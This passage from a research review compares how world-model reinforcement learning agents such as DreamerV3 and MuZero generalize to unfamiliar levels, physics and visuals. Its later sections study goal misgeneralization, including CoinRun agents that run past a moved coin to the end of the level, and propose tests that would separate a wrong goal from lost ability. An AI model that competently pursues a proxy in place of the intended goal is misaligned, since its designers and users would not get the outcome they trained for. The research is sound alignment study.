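where $o_t$ is the current observation, $a_t$ is the action and $f$ is the prediction. The same ball in the same position falls faster under stronger gravity, so the prediction can only be accurate if $e_t$ contains information about gravity. DreamerV3's encoder then receives $e_t$ along with each observation. In some versions an additional loss keeps $e_t$ consistent with Dreamer's own state code. This helped with the ball but mostly not with the walker.

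All agents did well on new settings within the training range, scoring between 0.92 and 0.95 with the ball and between 0.94 and 0.97 with the walker. The table shows their scores outside that range. The DreamerV3 scores are calculated from the percentage gains that Röder and colleagues report. The agents in the last two rows received the true parameter values, either in the encoder alone or throughout the model and policy.

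| Agent | Ball, exact state | Ball, images | Walker, exact state |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, varied training | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| DALI, best version | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| True context in encoder | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| True context throughout | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.75 |

With the ball, DreamerV3 kept only about a fifth of its score when it received the exact positions and speeds, and about 15 percent when it worked from images. With the walker, it kept nearly four-fifths. The walker's joint strength stayed closer to the training values, which probably made that test easier. Some of the ball settings may also be very hard for any agent, but no agent was trained at those settings for comparison, so we don't know what score is possible.

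DALI scored nearly twice as high as DreamerV3 with the ball, but its score was still more than 60 percent lower than within the training range. The improvement also varied across the ten training runs. Röder and colleagues estimate that a randomly chosen DALI run would beat a randomly chosen DreamerV3 run a little more than 60 percent of the time.

DALI also outscored agents that knew the true gravity and string length. Röder and colleagues suggest that those agents overfitted to the values they saw in training. A policy trained only on gravity values between 4.9 and 14.7 has never had to act on an input of 19.6. However, knowing the true values helped in some tests with images. With the walker, for example, the agent with the true context in its encoder scored 0.78 outside the training range, while DALI scored 0.76.

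To find out what the vector contained, the team changed one of its eight numbers and used the world model to simulate the ball swinging freely. The simulated ball moved as if its string were shorter and gravity stronger. That number apparently represented both, perhaps because they have similar effects. The duration of a pendulum's small swings depends only on the ratio of string length to gravity, so timing alone can't distinguish a shorter string from stronger gravity.

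The paper also argues mathematically that DreamerV3's memory loses information about the context because it must also store everything else about the episode. But its theorem states only that DALI's memory holds at least as much information about the context as DreamerV3's, minus a small error, which would also be true if the two held the same amount. The case for a separate context network therefore depends on the experiments, which compare versions of Dreamer only with each other.

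### A drone among more obstacles

Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026), in *Flying on Imagination*, measured both how well a world model predicts unfamiliar surroundings and how well its agent performs in them. They trained DreamerV3 to fly a small drone through a simulated room 16 metres long and 7 metres wide, with five upright panels as obstacles. The drone had a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in front of it. The agent received more reward the closer the drone got to its destination, and a bonus for arriving early.

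The team trained four agents. The first always trained with the same arrangement of panels, and the second trained with five arrangements. For the third, the program drew new positions every time from a sequence that spreads the panels evenly over the room. For the fourth, it placed each panel independently at random, which sometimes produces clusters. The team first trained each agent's world model on recordings of exploratory flights, then trained it further along with the agent's policy.

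Every agent flew 200 test episodes on each type of course and another 200 in a shifted test with ten obstacles. The table shows success rates in percent. The last column gives the error in the depth images that each model predicted on fully random courses after receiving one second of real observations. The team measured this error before training the policies.

| Training courses | Same type | Fully random | Ten obstacles | Prediction error, fully random |
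|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layout | 99.5 | 75.0 | 54.5 | 3.07 |
| Five layouts | 88.5 | 90.0 | 55.5 | 3.56 |
| Evenly spread | 92.5 | 89.5 | 72.0 | 2.50 |
| Fully random | 88.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 1.47 |

The agent trained on one layout was nearly perfect there but scored about 25 percentage points lower on random courses. Training on five layouts removed that gap, but only the two agents trained on constantly changing courses did better with ten obstacles. In every test, nearly all of the drones' failures were collisions rather than timeouts.

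Prediction accuracy and agent success were only loosely related. The two models trained on constantly changing courses had the lowest errors on random courses, and their agents did best with ten obstacles. But varied training could have improved both accuracy and success without one causing the other. The model trained on five layouts had the highest error on random courses, yet its agent succeeded there as often as the agent with the most accurate model.

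This mismatch arises partly because the prediction measure averages error over the whole depth image. A model can score badly by misjudging all distances slightly, even if it puts the edges of obstacles in the right place. Policy training added to the mismatch, because predictions over longer imagined sequences became less accurate while the agents were learning to fly. Zanatta and colleagues selected the final versions by success rate rather than prediction accuracy.

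They also suggest that too much randomness may interfere with learning, because the agent trained on evenly spread panels beat the one trained on fully random panels. The results are too close to support this. With 200 episodes, a difference of 72 to 67 percent could easily be due to chance, and each agent represents a single training run. The gap of about 17 points between the agent trained on evenly spread panels and the two trained on fixed layouts is much more convincing.

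After a million steps, PPO, the model-free comparison, had not succeeded once on any type of course. It needed between 1.9 and 7.5 million steps to match the Dreamer agents. After 15 million steps it had overtaken them on all four types, for example by 98.9 to 88.5 percent with five layouts. Dreamer's one million steps also appear to leave out the recorded flights its world models first learned from. Zanatta and colleagues did not test PPO with ten obstacles, so the comparison shows that Dreamer learns faster but not that it generalizes better.

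The agents then flew a real drone without further training. In a corridor with five panels, all four agents completed all three of their flights. In an L-shaped corridor with industrial objects, the agent trained on one layout failed every flight, and the other three agents completed all of theirs. Three flights per agent is a small sample, but the result matches the simulations, in which training on five layouts worked much better than training on one.

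In another experiment, the team cut off the drone's sensors after 2.5 seconds and let the policy act on positions and depth images predicted by the world model. All four agents still reached a target 12 metres from the start without hitting either of two panels. On a longer course, one drone covered 24.7 metres while alternating between 2.5 seconds of real observations and 5 seconds of predictions. The prediction error grew from 0.030 in the first half-second without sensors to 0.048 after five seconds, then fell when the sensors came back. Over these few seconds, Dreamer's predictions stayed accurate enough for the drone to fly safely among obstacles it had just seen.

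### The same tasks with different colours, lights and cameras

*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle changes in a scene's appearance. The agents trained on clean images of six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies walk, run, balance or reach for a target, and four robot-arm tasks from the Robosuite simulator. The test scenes had new colours on the body or background, videos playing in the background, different or moving lights, or a slightly displaced camera. The tasks and physics stayed the same, so the results don't show how an agent would handle a new maze or obstacle course.

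The team's method, VIGOR, teaches a world model to make the same predictions however the scene looks. They developed it for TD-MPC2, an agent that searches through predicted futures before it acts, and then adapted it to DreamerV3. In the TD-MPC2 version, every training image gets a small random shift, and half of them also get a random photograph blended over them. The model has to predict the same future with or without the photograph. Its loss is

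$$L=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\lVert \hat z_{t+h}-z_{t+h}\rVert^2$$

where $\hat z_{t+h}$ is the state it predicts $h$ steps ahead, often from a blended image, and $z_{t+h}$ is the encoding of the real image at that step without a photograph. Another loss makes the encodings of the same image with and without the photograph more alike.

The table shows average scores in the altered scenes over ten training runs. A perfect score on a control-suite task is 1,000. DrQ-v2 is a general model-free agent that trains on slightly shifted images. SVEA and SRM are model-free methods designed to cope with visual changes.

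| Agent | World model? | Control suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 with VIGOR | Yes | 777.6 | 131.8 |
| DreamerV3 with VIGOR | Yes | 767.8 | 98.1 |
| SRM | No | 752.0 | 91.8 |
| SVEA | No | 726.2 | 82.8 |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | 635.3 | 64.3 |
| DrQ-v2 | No | 626.1 | 41.0 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 599.1 | 40.2 |

Plain DreamerV3 scored about the same as DrQ-v2 on the control suite and clearly lower than SVEA. Adding VIGOR raised its score by 132.5 points, putting it above every model-free method that Park and colleagues tested, including these two. An agent's score depended much more on whether it had been trained to handle visual changes than on whether it had a world model.

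These averages reflect both robustness and skill at the task itself, and one task lowers DreamerV3's average considerably. In Finger Spin, where a simulated finger has to keep an object spinning, DreamerV3 scored 268 and DrQ-v2 scored 722. On the other five tasks, DreamerV3 averaged 709 without any training for altered scenes, about 100 points more than DrQ-v2, the general model-free agent (607), and close to SVEA (723). It is unclear from these scores whether DreamerV3 failed at Finger Spin because of the altered images or because it had never learned the task well.

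Park and colleagues argue that visual changes are especially harmful to agents with world models, because an unfamiliar background produces a wrong encoding and each predicted step adds to the error. When they removed the loss on predicted states from the TD-MPC2 version, its score fell by 11 percent on two control-suite tasks and by 54 percent on two Robosuite tasks. Removing the loss on encodings lowered the scores by only 7 and 12 percent. The argument fits TD-MPC2 better than DreamerV3, which doesn't search through predicted futures when it acts. That may be one reason TD-MPC2 scored lowest without VIGOR and gained the most from it.

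With photographs blended into the training images but without the two losses, the TD-MPC2 version kept 76 percent of its full score on the control-suite tasks and 33 percent on the Robosuite ones. Using strongly altered images for the whole batch instead of half of it reduced the control-suite score to 48 percent, apparently because it made training unstable.

VIGOR also works best for changes that do not alter the shapes in the image. The standard tests move the camera only slightly, and Park and colleagues found that rotating it remained difficult even with their method. Rotation changes where everything appears and how it moves across the image, and blending photographs into the training images does not prepare an agent for that.

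## The moved coin: an experiment that separates lost ability from a wrong goal

Most of the tests described so far report only scores, and a low score could come from either lost ability or a wrong goal. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues separated the two by moving the coin in CoinRun and recording where the agent went. Their paper is an early version of the 2022 paper in which Langosco and colleagues listed the preconditions for goal misgeneralization.

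The original experiment used PPO, a model-free algorithm, and the replication and two later studies described below also used model-free agents. Together, these studies show how to detect a wrong goal and what makes one more likely, but they don't show whether a world model would change the outcome.

### Three ways an episode can end

The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 ordinary levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. The test levels were new, and the coin was in a random place that the agent could reach. Each test episode had one of three outcomes:

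- The agent takes the coin.
- The agent misses the coin and reaches the end of the level, which counts as a goal failure.
- The agent dies or gets stuck before reaching either, which counts as a capability failure.

The agent avoided obstacles and enemies competently but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

The sorting has two weaknesses, and both make a wrong goal look rarer than it is. An agent that runs into the coin by accident counts as successful. An agent that passes the coin and then dies counts as a capability failure, although it had already ignored the coin.

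The first weakness can be fixed simply by making the coin invisible and measuring how often the agent still hits it. Shah and colleagues included this check when they replicated the experiment. They used V-MPO, another model-free algorithm, and gave the agent a memory, which Koch and colleagues' agent did not have. They averaged their results over ten training runs and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes.

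Their agent also ran to the end of the level and typically ignored a coin placed in the middle. It earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or hidden, so it apparently collected coins only by accident. The replication shows that the failure does not depend on PPO or on a lack of memory.

### A few random coins in training

To see how easily training could correct the goal, Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in 1, 2, 5 or 10 percent of levels. Goal failures became less common as this share rose. The paper plots the rates without tabulating them, but a reader's comment gives a rough idea of their size. Commenting on the team's forum post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), adamShimi observed that random coins in 2 percent of training levels cut goal failures to about a third, but that capability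 failures became more frequent.

The second observation does not necessarily mean that the agents became worse players. These invented results for 100 episodes show why:

| Training | Takes the coin | Reaches the end without it | Dies or gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin always at the end | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| A few random coins | 65 | 20 | 15 |

The second agent dies or gets stuck 1.5 times as often as the first, yet it collects more than twice as many coins. Going after a coin may require difficult jumps that an agent running straight for the exit never attempts. The commenter similarly suggested that a few random coins teach an agent that it should do more than run to the right, but that it doesn't yet have the skill to do so. Nobody appears to have tested either explanation.

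Shah and colleagues instead placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20 percent of every training level, which was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere in the test levels. Their program chose positions in steps of 10 percent of the level's length, so about two-thirds of the training coins must have been slightly away from the end. Koch and colleagues displaced only a few of the training coins, but these could be anywhere in the level. Both methods weakened the link between the coin and the end of the level.

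### Running right and valuing the wall

The agent headed for the end of the level, but several goals could produce that behaviour. To learn more about the agent's goal, Koch and colleagues examined PPO's critic, the network that estimates future reward, in the 2022 version of their paper. PPO uses the critic to train the policy but not to choose moves during a test. They compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different parts of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

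The researchers then replaced the solid wall at the end of the level with one the agent could pass through. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. The policy had therefore learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to reaching the wall. An agent that chooses moves by searching with its value estimates, as MuZero does, might behave differently.

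jbkjr and Langosco found the same failure in a CoinRun agent that other researchers had published with an article on interpreting its network. In ordinary levels, the interpretation tools had suggested that the agent's critic assigned value to the coin. When the coin was moved, the agent ignored it and ran to the end, and the tools generally no longer showed the coin adding value. But Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the article, noted that the agent had been trained on an older version of CoinRun with slightly different graphics, so the test had changed more than the coin's position.

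Koch and colleagues also tried to separate the two failures by calculation instead of sorting outcomes by hand. They computed how probable a recorded path would be if an agent were heading for some goal, and how probable if it were following fixed reactions to whatever was in front of it. They tested this on scripted paths in a 20×20 grid. A path that led efficiently to the wrong place had a probability of 0.9999 of coming from a goal-directed agent, the same as a path to the right place. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route had a probability of 0.07. The method requires a list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so it could not easily replace sorting by hand in CoinRun.

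### How rare the revealing levels can be

Placing the coin at random in two percent of training levels helped a great deal in CoinRun, but a designer may not know which coincidence in the training levels to break, and levels that break it may be much rarer. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how rare such levels can be before training fails to correct the agent's goal. It calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still do badly at the real one.

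Their first result explains why ordinary training can miss these levels. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels is distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 point in each distinguishing one, so its average score satisfies

$$V_{\text{proxy}}\ge V_{\text{best}}-\alpha$$

If 1 percent of levels are distinguishing, pursuing the wrong goal lowers the average return by at most 0.01. Training rarely finds a perfect policy, and it may stop at one this close to the best. Whether it does depends on which goal the network learns more easily, and the theorem does not cover that.

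The alternative is to concentrate on levels where the agent has the most room for improvement. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible score minus the agent's own:

$$G(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\theta)-V(\pi,\theta)$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\theta$ is the level and $V$ is the expected score. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret, over every possible mixture of levels, is as small as it can be. An agent that always runs to the usual place has high regret wherever the reward is somewhere else, so training keeps returning to such levels however rare they were at first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of this ideal is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best score on any mixture of the levels. The proof assumes that training can reach the distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct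 in them.

The experiments tested how close practical methods come to this. All the methods trained agents with PPO in small mazes and differed only in how they chose the levels. In the first task, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse earns reward for opening chests with keys. Chests outnumber keys in most training levels but not in the distinguishing levels, where an agent that has learned to value keys collects more than it needs.

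The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001 to 10 percent, with further runs at 0 and 100 percent. Ordinary training, which draws levels at random, produced the wrong goal in the corner and key tasks until the share reached about 10 percent. In the dish task, about 1 percent was enough to prevent it. The failing agents still did well on ordinary levels, and on distinguishing levels they scored high on the proxy goal. Scoring the proxy goal separately, like sorting episodes in CoinRun, distinguishes a wrong goal from lost ability, because an agent that had lost its ability would score badly on both goals.

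Two methods chose levels by estimated regret. One was a version of PLR, the level-replay method that improved PPO on Procgen. This version trained agents only on stored levels with high regret. The other, ACCEL, also created new levels by making small random changes to stored ones. In the corner task, agents trained with either method learned the right goal when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing. Agents trained with ACCEL learned it in all three tasks at every share above zero, even 0.001 percent, but only when ACCEL estimated regret from the true best score for each level.

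Without that information, the methods have to estimate the best possible score from the highest one the agent has achieved in the level. In the key task, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. Distinguishing levels in that task contain few chests, so the agent seldom gets a high score by luck, and the method underestimates how much the agent could improve. Regret-based training is a promising remedy, but it can fail when the agent has never found the better behaviour by chance.

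Some agents also learned goals that were only partly right. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese through 122 positions in one maze, some agents collected it in only part of the maze. Agents trained with better methods or more distinguishing levels succeeded in more positions. A test with the reward in only one new place could therefore make an agent's goal look better or worse than it is.

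### Choosing between two objects

The CoinRun test has a right goal and a wrong one, but experimenters can also test which goal an agent prefers when neither is clearly correct. Koch and colleagues did this with an agent trained to reach a yellow gem in mazes. When the test maze contained a yellow star and a red gem, the agent almost always went to the star, so it had generalized by colour rather than shape.

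Brown and Young (2026) ran this kind of test systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO to train agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in 8×8 mazes. They then trained some of the agents on a second object. The main analysis covers 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

Each agent then faced all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, for 100 episodes per pair. Brown and Young recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps. This third outcome separates failures from preferences, but it doesn't distinguish agents that got stuck from agents that weren't pursuing either object.

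To find out whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and assumed that

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs. Erratic choices could not be predicted this way, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences among objects and pairings that had never appeared in training.

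Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour did, the opposite of what Koch and colleagues found with the gem and star. Both teams used PPO and image networks, so the result evidently depends on details such as which colours and shapes the agent sees. A test with a single pair of objects is therefore weak evidence of which features an agent will follow in general.

Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second. Brown and Young model this by giving each colour and shape a value and assuming that training raises the values of the current goal's features only until their total reaches a target. A simplified example with a target of 4 shows how an old goal can persist:

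| Feature | After training on a red cross | After further training on a red ring |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 3 |
| Cross | 2 | 2 |
| Ring | 0 | 1 |

After the first stage, a red ring is worth 2, so the second stage adds only 1 each to red and ring. The red ring is then worth 4, but the red cross is worth 5. By the formula above, this agent would choose the cross 73 percent of the time, even though its latest training rewarded only the ring. The full model also allows some features to be learned faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. Its 57 parameters were fitted across 298 agents, some of which trained with an unrewarded object in the maze. It predicted preferences better than versions that ignored the first stage. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, a version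 that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so the order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

Brown and Young trained each agent only once and left other algorithms to future work. Researchers could run the same test on MuZero or Dreamer without changing the mazes, since it only requires recording which object the agent reaches first.

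## Are the failures of model-based agents lost ability or a wrong goal?

Nobody appears to have run the two-object test on MuZero or Dreamer. As of October 2026, no published experiment on any agent with a world model seems to have moved the coin or otherwise separated a proxy goal from the reward on unseen levels. We therefore have to infer why these agents fail from scores that researchers collected for other purposes. In most cases, those scores aren't enough to tell whether the agent lost ability or pursued the wrong goal, though in a few they are.

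### The nearest existing tests

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered 17 Atari games, mostly making them easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped the cars. In Pong, they froze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was heading towards the agent. To check that people could cope with the changes, they had 128 people practise an original game and then play an altered one. Every type of agent lost a significant part of its score across the full set of changes. The agents included Q-learning, PPO and several object-based designs, but none had a world model.

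A drop of this kind doesn't by itself show a wrong goal. In Pong, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, and agents learn to use the paddle's position to locate the ball. An agent that misses the ball when it loses this cue has lost an ability. Shah and colleagues call a failure a wrong goal only if the agent does nearly as well as possible at some non-trivial task in the new setting, and missing the ball is not such a task.

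Other researchers did change the reward for agents with world models, but let them keep learning afterwards. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on tasks with two targets in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022). In one task, a simulated arm earns 4 points at one target and 2 at the other. Once the agent has learned this, the better target's reward drops to 1, and the agent gets new experience only near that target. An agent that uses its model well should need no other new experience, because it already knows how to reach the other target. Both agents adapted poorly. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) describes a similar test of MuZero in Mountain Car, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. MuZero did much better than Sarsa(λ), a standard model-free method, but still fell well short of ideal model-based behaviour.

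An agent that keeps steering skilfully to the old target resembles one that runs past a coin that has been moved. However, these agents failed to unlearn what they had learned earlier, even after further training, which is a different problem from meeting an unseen level. A low score could also mean that the new training disrupted their skills.

### What the CoinRun scores rule out

MuZero's CoinRun result is easier to diagnose because Anand and colleagues left the coin at the end of every level. MuZero collected the coin in 99 percent of training levels and 82 percent of new ones. An agent that only pursues the end of the level would still get the coin, so a preference for the end over the coin can't have caused any of this drop. In the new levels where it failed to get the coin, MuZero must have died, got stuck or run out of time before reaching it.

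This looks like lost ability, but an agent that learned some other proxy goal might also fail on ordinary levels. Langosco and colleagues mention a tall, left-facing wall as a possible goal in CoinRun, and an agent with that goal might stop at a similar wall halfway through a new level. Such mistakes should be rare after 500 varied training levels, but ruling them out would require recordings of the failed episodes.

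The other agents' scores also suggest lost ability. Reconstruction raised MuZero's success rate on new levels to 84 percent, the contrastive loss to about 86 percent and the self-predictive loss to about 87 percent, while success on the training levels barely changed. A model that represents more of the screen should help an agent notice an unfamiliar chasm. The success rate of the Q-learning control, which doesn't search, also fell from about 93 to 79 percent.

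As with any score on ordinary CoinRun levels, MuZero's successes don't reveal its goal either.

### Old routes and old destinations in Maze and Heist

In Maze, MuZero did worse on new levels than a policy that can't see the screen. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents in a version of this game where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and those agents later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In the ordinary game the cheese can be anywhere, so no single place could become a proxy for it. But with only 500 training mazes, an agent could learn a separate destination for each one. In a new maze that looks like a training maze, it might then head for where the cheese was in the training maze.

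The agent has a wrong goal if it finds its way around the new walls to the cheese's old spot, because it is then competently pursuing a proxy. If it instead repeats a memorized sequence of moves and runs into walls, it has lost the ability to solve the maze. Either behavior would explain a score below the blind baseline. To tell them apart, researchers could find the training maze most similar to each failed test maze and check whether the agent ended up where the cheese had been in that training maze.

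In Heist, the keys are another possible proxy. Langosco and colleagues adapted the game into an earlier version of the keys-and-chests task, in which only the chests earn reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels reversed that ratio. The PPO agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes they spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in their inventory display. MuZero may likewise have learned to overvalue keys in Heist, but it failed in 70 percent of its training levels, so it probably hadn't learned to pursue anything in the game competently.

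### What the other failures leave open

The table applies the same reasoning to the clearest failures of model-based agents.

| Agent and test | What happened | Ruled out | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero, new CoinRun levels | Success fell from 99% to 82% | Preferring the end to the coin as the cause | Deaths, stalls and timeouts; perhaps a mistaken landmark |
| MuZero, new mazes | Success fell from 75% to 25% | One fixed place as the goal | Old destinations, old routes or wandering |
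| MuZero, new Heist levels | Success fell from 30% to 6% | Loss of a well-learned skill | Overvalued keys, old routes or wandering |
| MuZero, FruitBot and Chaser | Low scores in training and on new levels | New layouts as the main cause | Failure to learn the game |
| MuZero, long searches in new Minipacman mazes | Scores fell with the learned model but rose with a perfect one | Wrong values as the only cause | Model errors, made worse by wrong values |
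| Skipper, new lava grids | The agent pursued impossible subgoals | A wrong final goal | Wrong estimates of what it can reach |
| LED-WM, new movements in MESSENGER | 52% wins, against 97% with familiar movements | Impossibly hard games as the main cause | Delivery to the wrong character or capture by the enemy |
| DreamerV3, ball and cup in unfamiliar gravity | The agent kept about a fifth of its score | Little | Poor control of the ball or settings too hard for any agent |
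| DreamerV3, drone among ten obstacles | 54.5% to 72% success; nearly all failures were collisions | Competent flight to a wrong place as the main cause | Poor avoidance or too much haste |

The drone experiment is the only one of these in which the researchers sorted a Dreamer agent's failures by type. Nearly all the failed drones crashed, which suggests lost ability, because a drone that flew skilfully to the wrong place would have run out of time instead. But the crashes could also come from a wrong goal. The agents earned a bonus for arriving early, so a drone that was able to avoid unfamiliar obstacles might still have crashed because it put too much weight on speed.

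Skipper's impossible subgoals have features of both lost ability and a wrong goal. Zhao argues that teaching a planner to reject such subgoals reduces both kinds of failure, because judging whether a subgoal is reachable is itself an ability, and a planner that judges this better favours fewer bad subgoals.

None of these cases demonstrates a wrong goal, and lost ability better explains several of them. But most of the tests changed the layout or physics without separating the reward from an obvious proxy, so a wrong goal could have gone unnoticed.

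### Where a wrong goal could enter

Learning an accurate world model doesn't guarantee that an agent has the right goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) discusses a theorem by Richens and Everitt which shows that a robustly capable agent must have learned the true causal dynamics of its environment. The theorem takes the agent's goal as given. In training, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level earn the same reward, so an agent could predict every jump and every enemy correctly and still pursue either one. The paper calls this goal-environment ambiguity.

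Judging from how model-based agents work, a wrong goal could enter them in at least four places. No published experiment shows which of these matters in CoinRun.

An agent's model might never encode the coin in CoinRun. In training, the end wall predicts the reward as well as the coin does, and it is larger. Tracking both wouldn't lower MuZero's loss. Plain MuZero's predictions failed to track the player's position in Chaser, but Anand and colleagues didn't check what its model encodes in CoinRun. DreamerV3 is trained to reconstruct the whole screen, so its model is more likely to encode the coin, although a small coin contributes little to the total error. An agent whose model omits the coin would run past it and appear to have a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues' definition would count this as goal misgeneralization, but Shah and colleagues' stricter definition might not, since the agent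 couldn't collect coins reliably without first learning to detect them.

If every coin in training is next to a wall, the reward predictor might respond to the wall instead of the coin, or predict a reward only when it detects both. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) studies a similar problem in reward models that learn from preference labels, which can come to rely on features that merely accompany the preferred outcome. The same ambiguity arises in MuZero and Dreamer, even though they learn from the game's real reward.

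PlaNet adapted poorly in the tests with two targets. An outdated critic or actor can't be the cause, because PlaNet searches for its actions and, as *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) explains, lacks DreamerV2's learned critic and actor. The cause must be in PlaNet's world model, which includes the reward predictor, or in its search.

MuZero's and Dreamer's critics might assign high value to the end of the level, as PPO's critic did. They would learn from the same kind of levels, so there is no obvious reason for them to value the coin instead.

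The policy might simply have learned to run right, as PPO's did, whatever the critic values.

A model can also fail to predict the route to a moved coin even if all its estimates of reward and value are correct. The *AnyGoal* (2026) benchmark tests whether world models predict well when a new goal requires new combinations of familiar states and actions, and a diverse set of models had difficulty with this. *AnyGoal* warns that models can learn shortcuts from the behaviour in their training data instead of learning what each action does. A model trained on an agent that always runs right might therefore predict poorly what happens when it turns back for a coin. The agent would still end up at the wall, but this would be a capability failure rather than a wrong goal.

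### A worked example: a coin three steps away

MuZero's search uses the reward predictor and the critic when choosing each move, while DreamerV3's actor chooses moves without using either. This difference should matter when the coin is moved, but no experiment has tested this.

Suppose the coin is worth 10 points and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.997, the discount that DreamerV3 uses. Anand and colleagues don't list a discount for MuZero on Procgen, so applying the same value to MuZero is an assumption. The agent is three steps from a moved coin and 20 steps from the end of the level, where there is no longer any reward. Its reward predictor is correct, but its critic still values the end as if the coin were there. The search compares

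$$10\times 0.997^{3}=9.91\qquad\text{and}\qquad 10\times 0.997^{20}=9.42$$

(MuZero's formula doesn't discount the first step, which would raise both numbers by 0.3 percent.) If the search reaches the coin, it finds the predicted reward of 10, so the agent should turn towards the coin despite its faulty critic.

Now suppose the coin is 12 steps behind the agent and the search looks only five steps ahead. The search can't reach the coin or the end of the level, so it relies on the critic's estimate of the value of the state each path leads to. The end is 15 steps away after five steps to the right, and 25 steps away after five steps back towards the coin. The critic's estimate doesn't account for the coin, so going back appears to be worth only $10\times 0.997^{30}$, or 9.14.

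| Option | Real discounted reward | Search's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Coin 3 steps away | 9.91 | 9.91 |
| Coin 12 steps behind the agent | 9.65 | 9.14 |
| End of the level, 20 steps away | 0 | 9.42 |

The same agent would therefore take the nearby coin and ignore the distant one. A test with coins at only one distance could make its goal look entirely right or entirely wrong.

Even the nearby coin may be hard for the search to find. Procgen games accept 15 actions, so there are 3,375 possible sequences of three actions, though some actions have the same effect. MuZero runs 50 simulations, and the output of its policy network determines which actions the search tries most. If the network gives running right a much higher probability than other actions, the search may never try the moves that lead to the coin.

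The difference between 9.91 and 9.42 is also small. If the critic overestimated the value of the end by slightly more than 5 percent, the end would have the higher estimated value. With a discount of 0.999, which Langosco and colleagues used for PPO, the values would be 9.97 and 9.80, and an overestimate of less than 2 percent would be enough.

If the reward predictor responds to the wall instead of the coin, a better search only finds a faster or safer route to the wall. Ngo and colleagues make the same argument about planners with biased reward models in general.

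Even with a perfect reward predictor, DreamerV3 could run past a nearby coin, because the predictor influences the actor only during training. The actor trained on play imagined by a model that had learned only from levels with the coin at the end. If the actor learned to run right in those levels, nothing corrects it when the coin moves.

### A test that could separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would train MuZero, DreamerV3, PPO and the Q-learning control from Anand and colleagues on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the end. It should use many training levels, such as the 100,000 that Langosco and colleagues used, because MuZero trained on only 500 failed in 18 percent of ordinary new levels, which would make a wrong goal harder to detect. The agents should have image networks of similar size, and the experimenters should compare them once they succeed equally often on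 ordinary new levels, even if some need more training.

The test levels would have coins at various distances from the agent's usual path. Reaching these coins should require no harder jumps than an ordinary level, or a drop in the number collected would be hard to interpret. Another agent, trained with coins in random places, could show how many of the test coins a capable player can collect.

The experimenters would sort the episodes into the same three outcomes as in the PPO experiment, record whether an agent that died had already passed the coin, and repeat the test with invisible coins. Langosco and colleagues (2022) counted deaths and stalls on the training environments but missed coins on the test levels. Counting every outcome on the same test levels would make the rates easier to compare. The experimenters could also score each agent separately on the proxy goal, here reaching the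 end of the level, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did in their mazes.

The experimenters would next place each agent one step from a coin with no wall nearby, one step from an end wall with no coin, next to both, and next to neither. In each case they would record the agent's predicted reward for the next step and its critic's estimate. PPO has no reward predictor, so they would record only its critic's estimate.

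*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) shows that a similar approach is practical by tracking DreamerV3's errors in predicting observations and rewards while parts of a simulation changed abruptly. In CoinRun, a reward predictor that associates reward with the wall would make two recognizable errors. It would predict 0 points at a moved coin, where the agent receives 10, and 10 points at the bare wall, where the agent receives 0.

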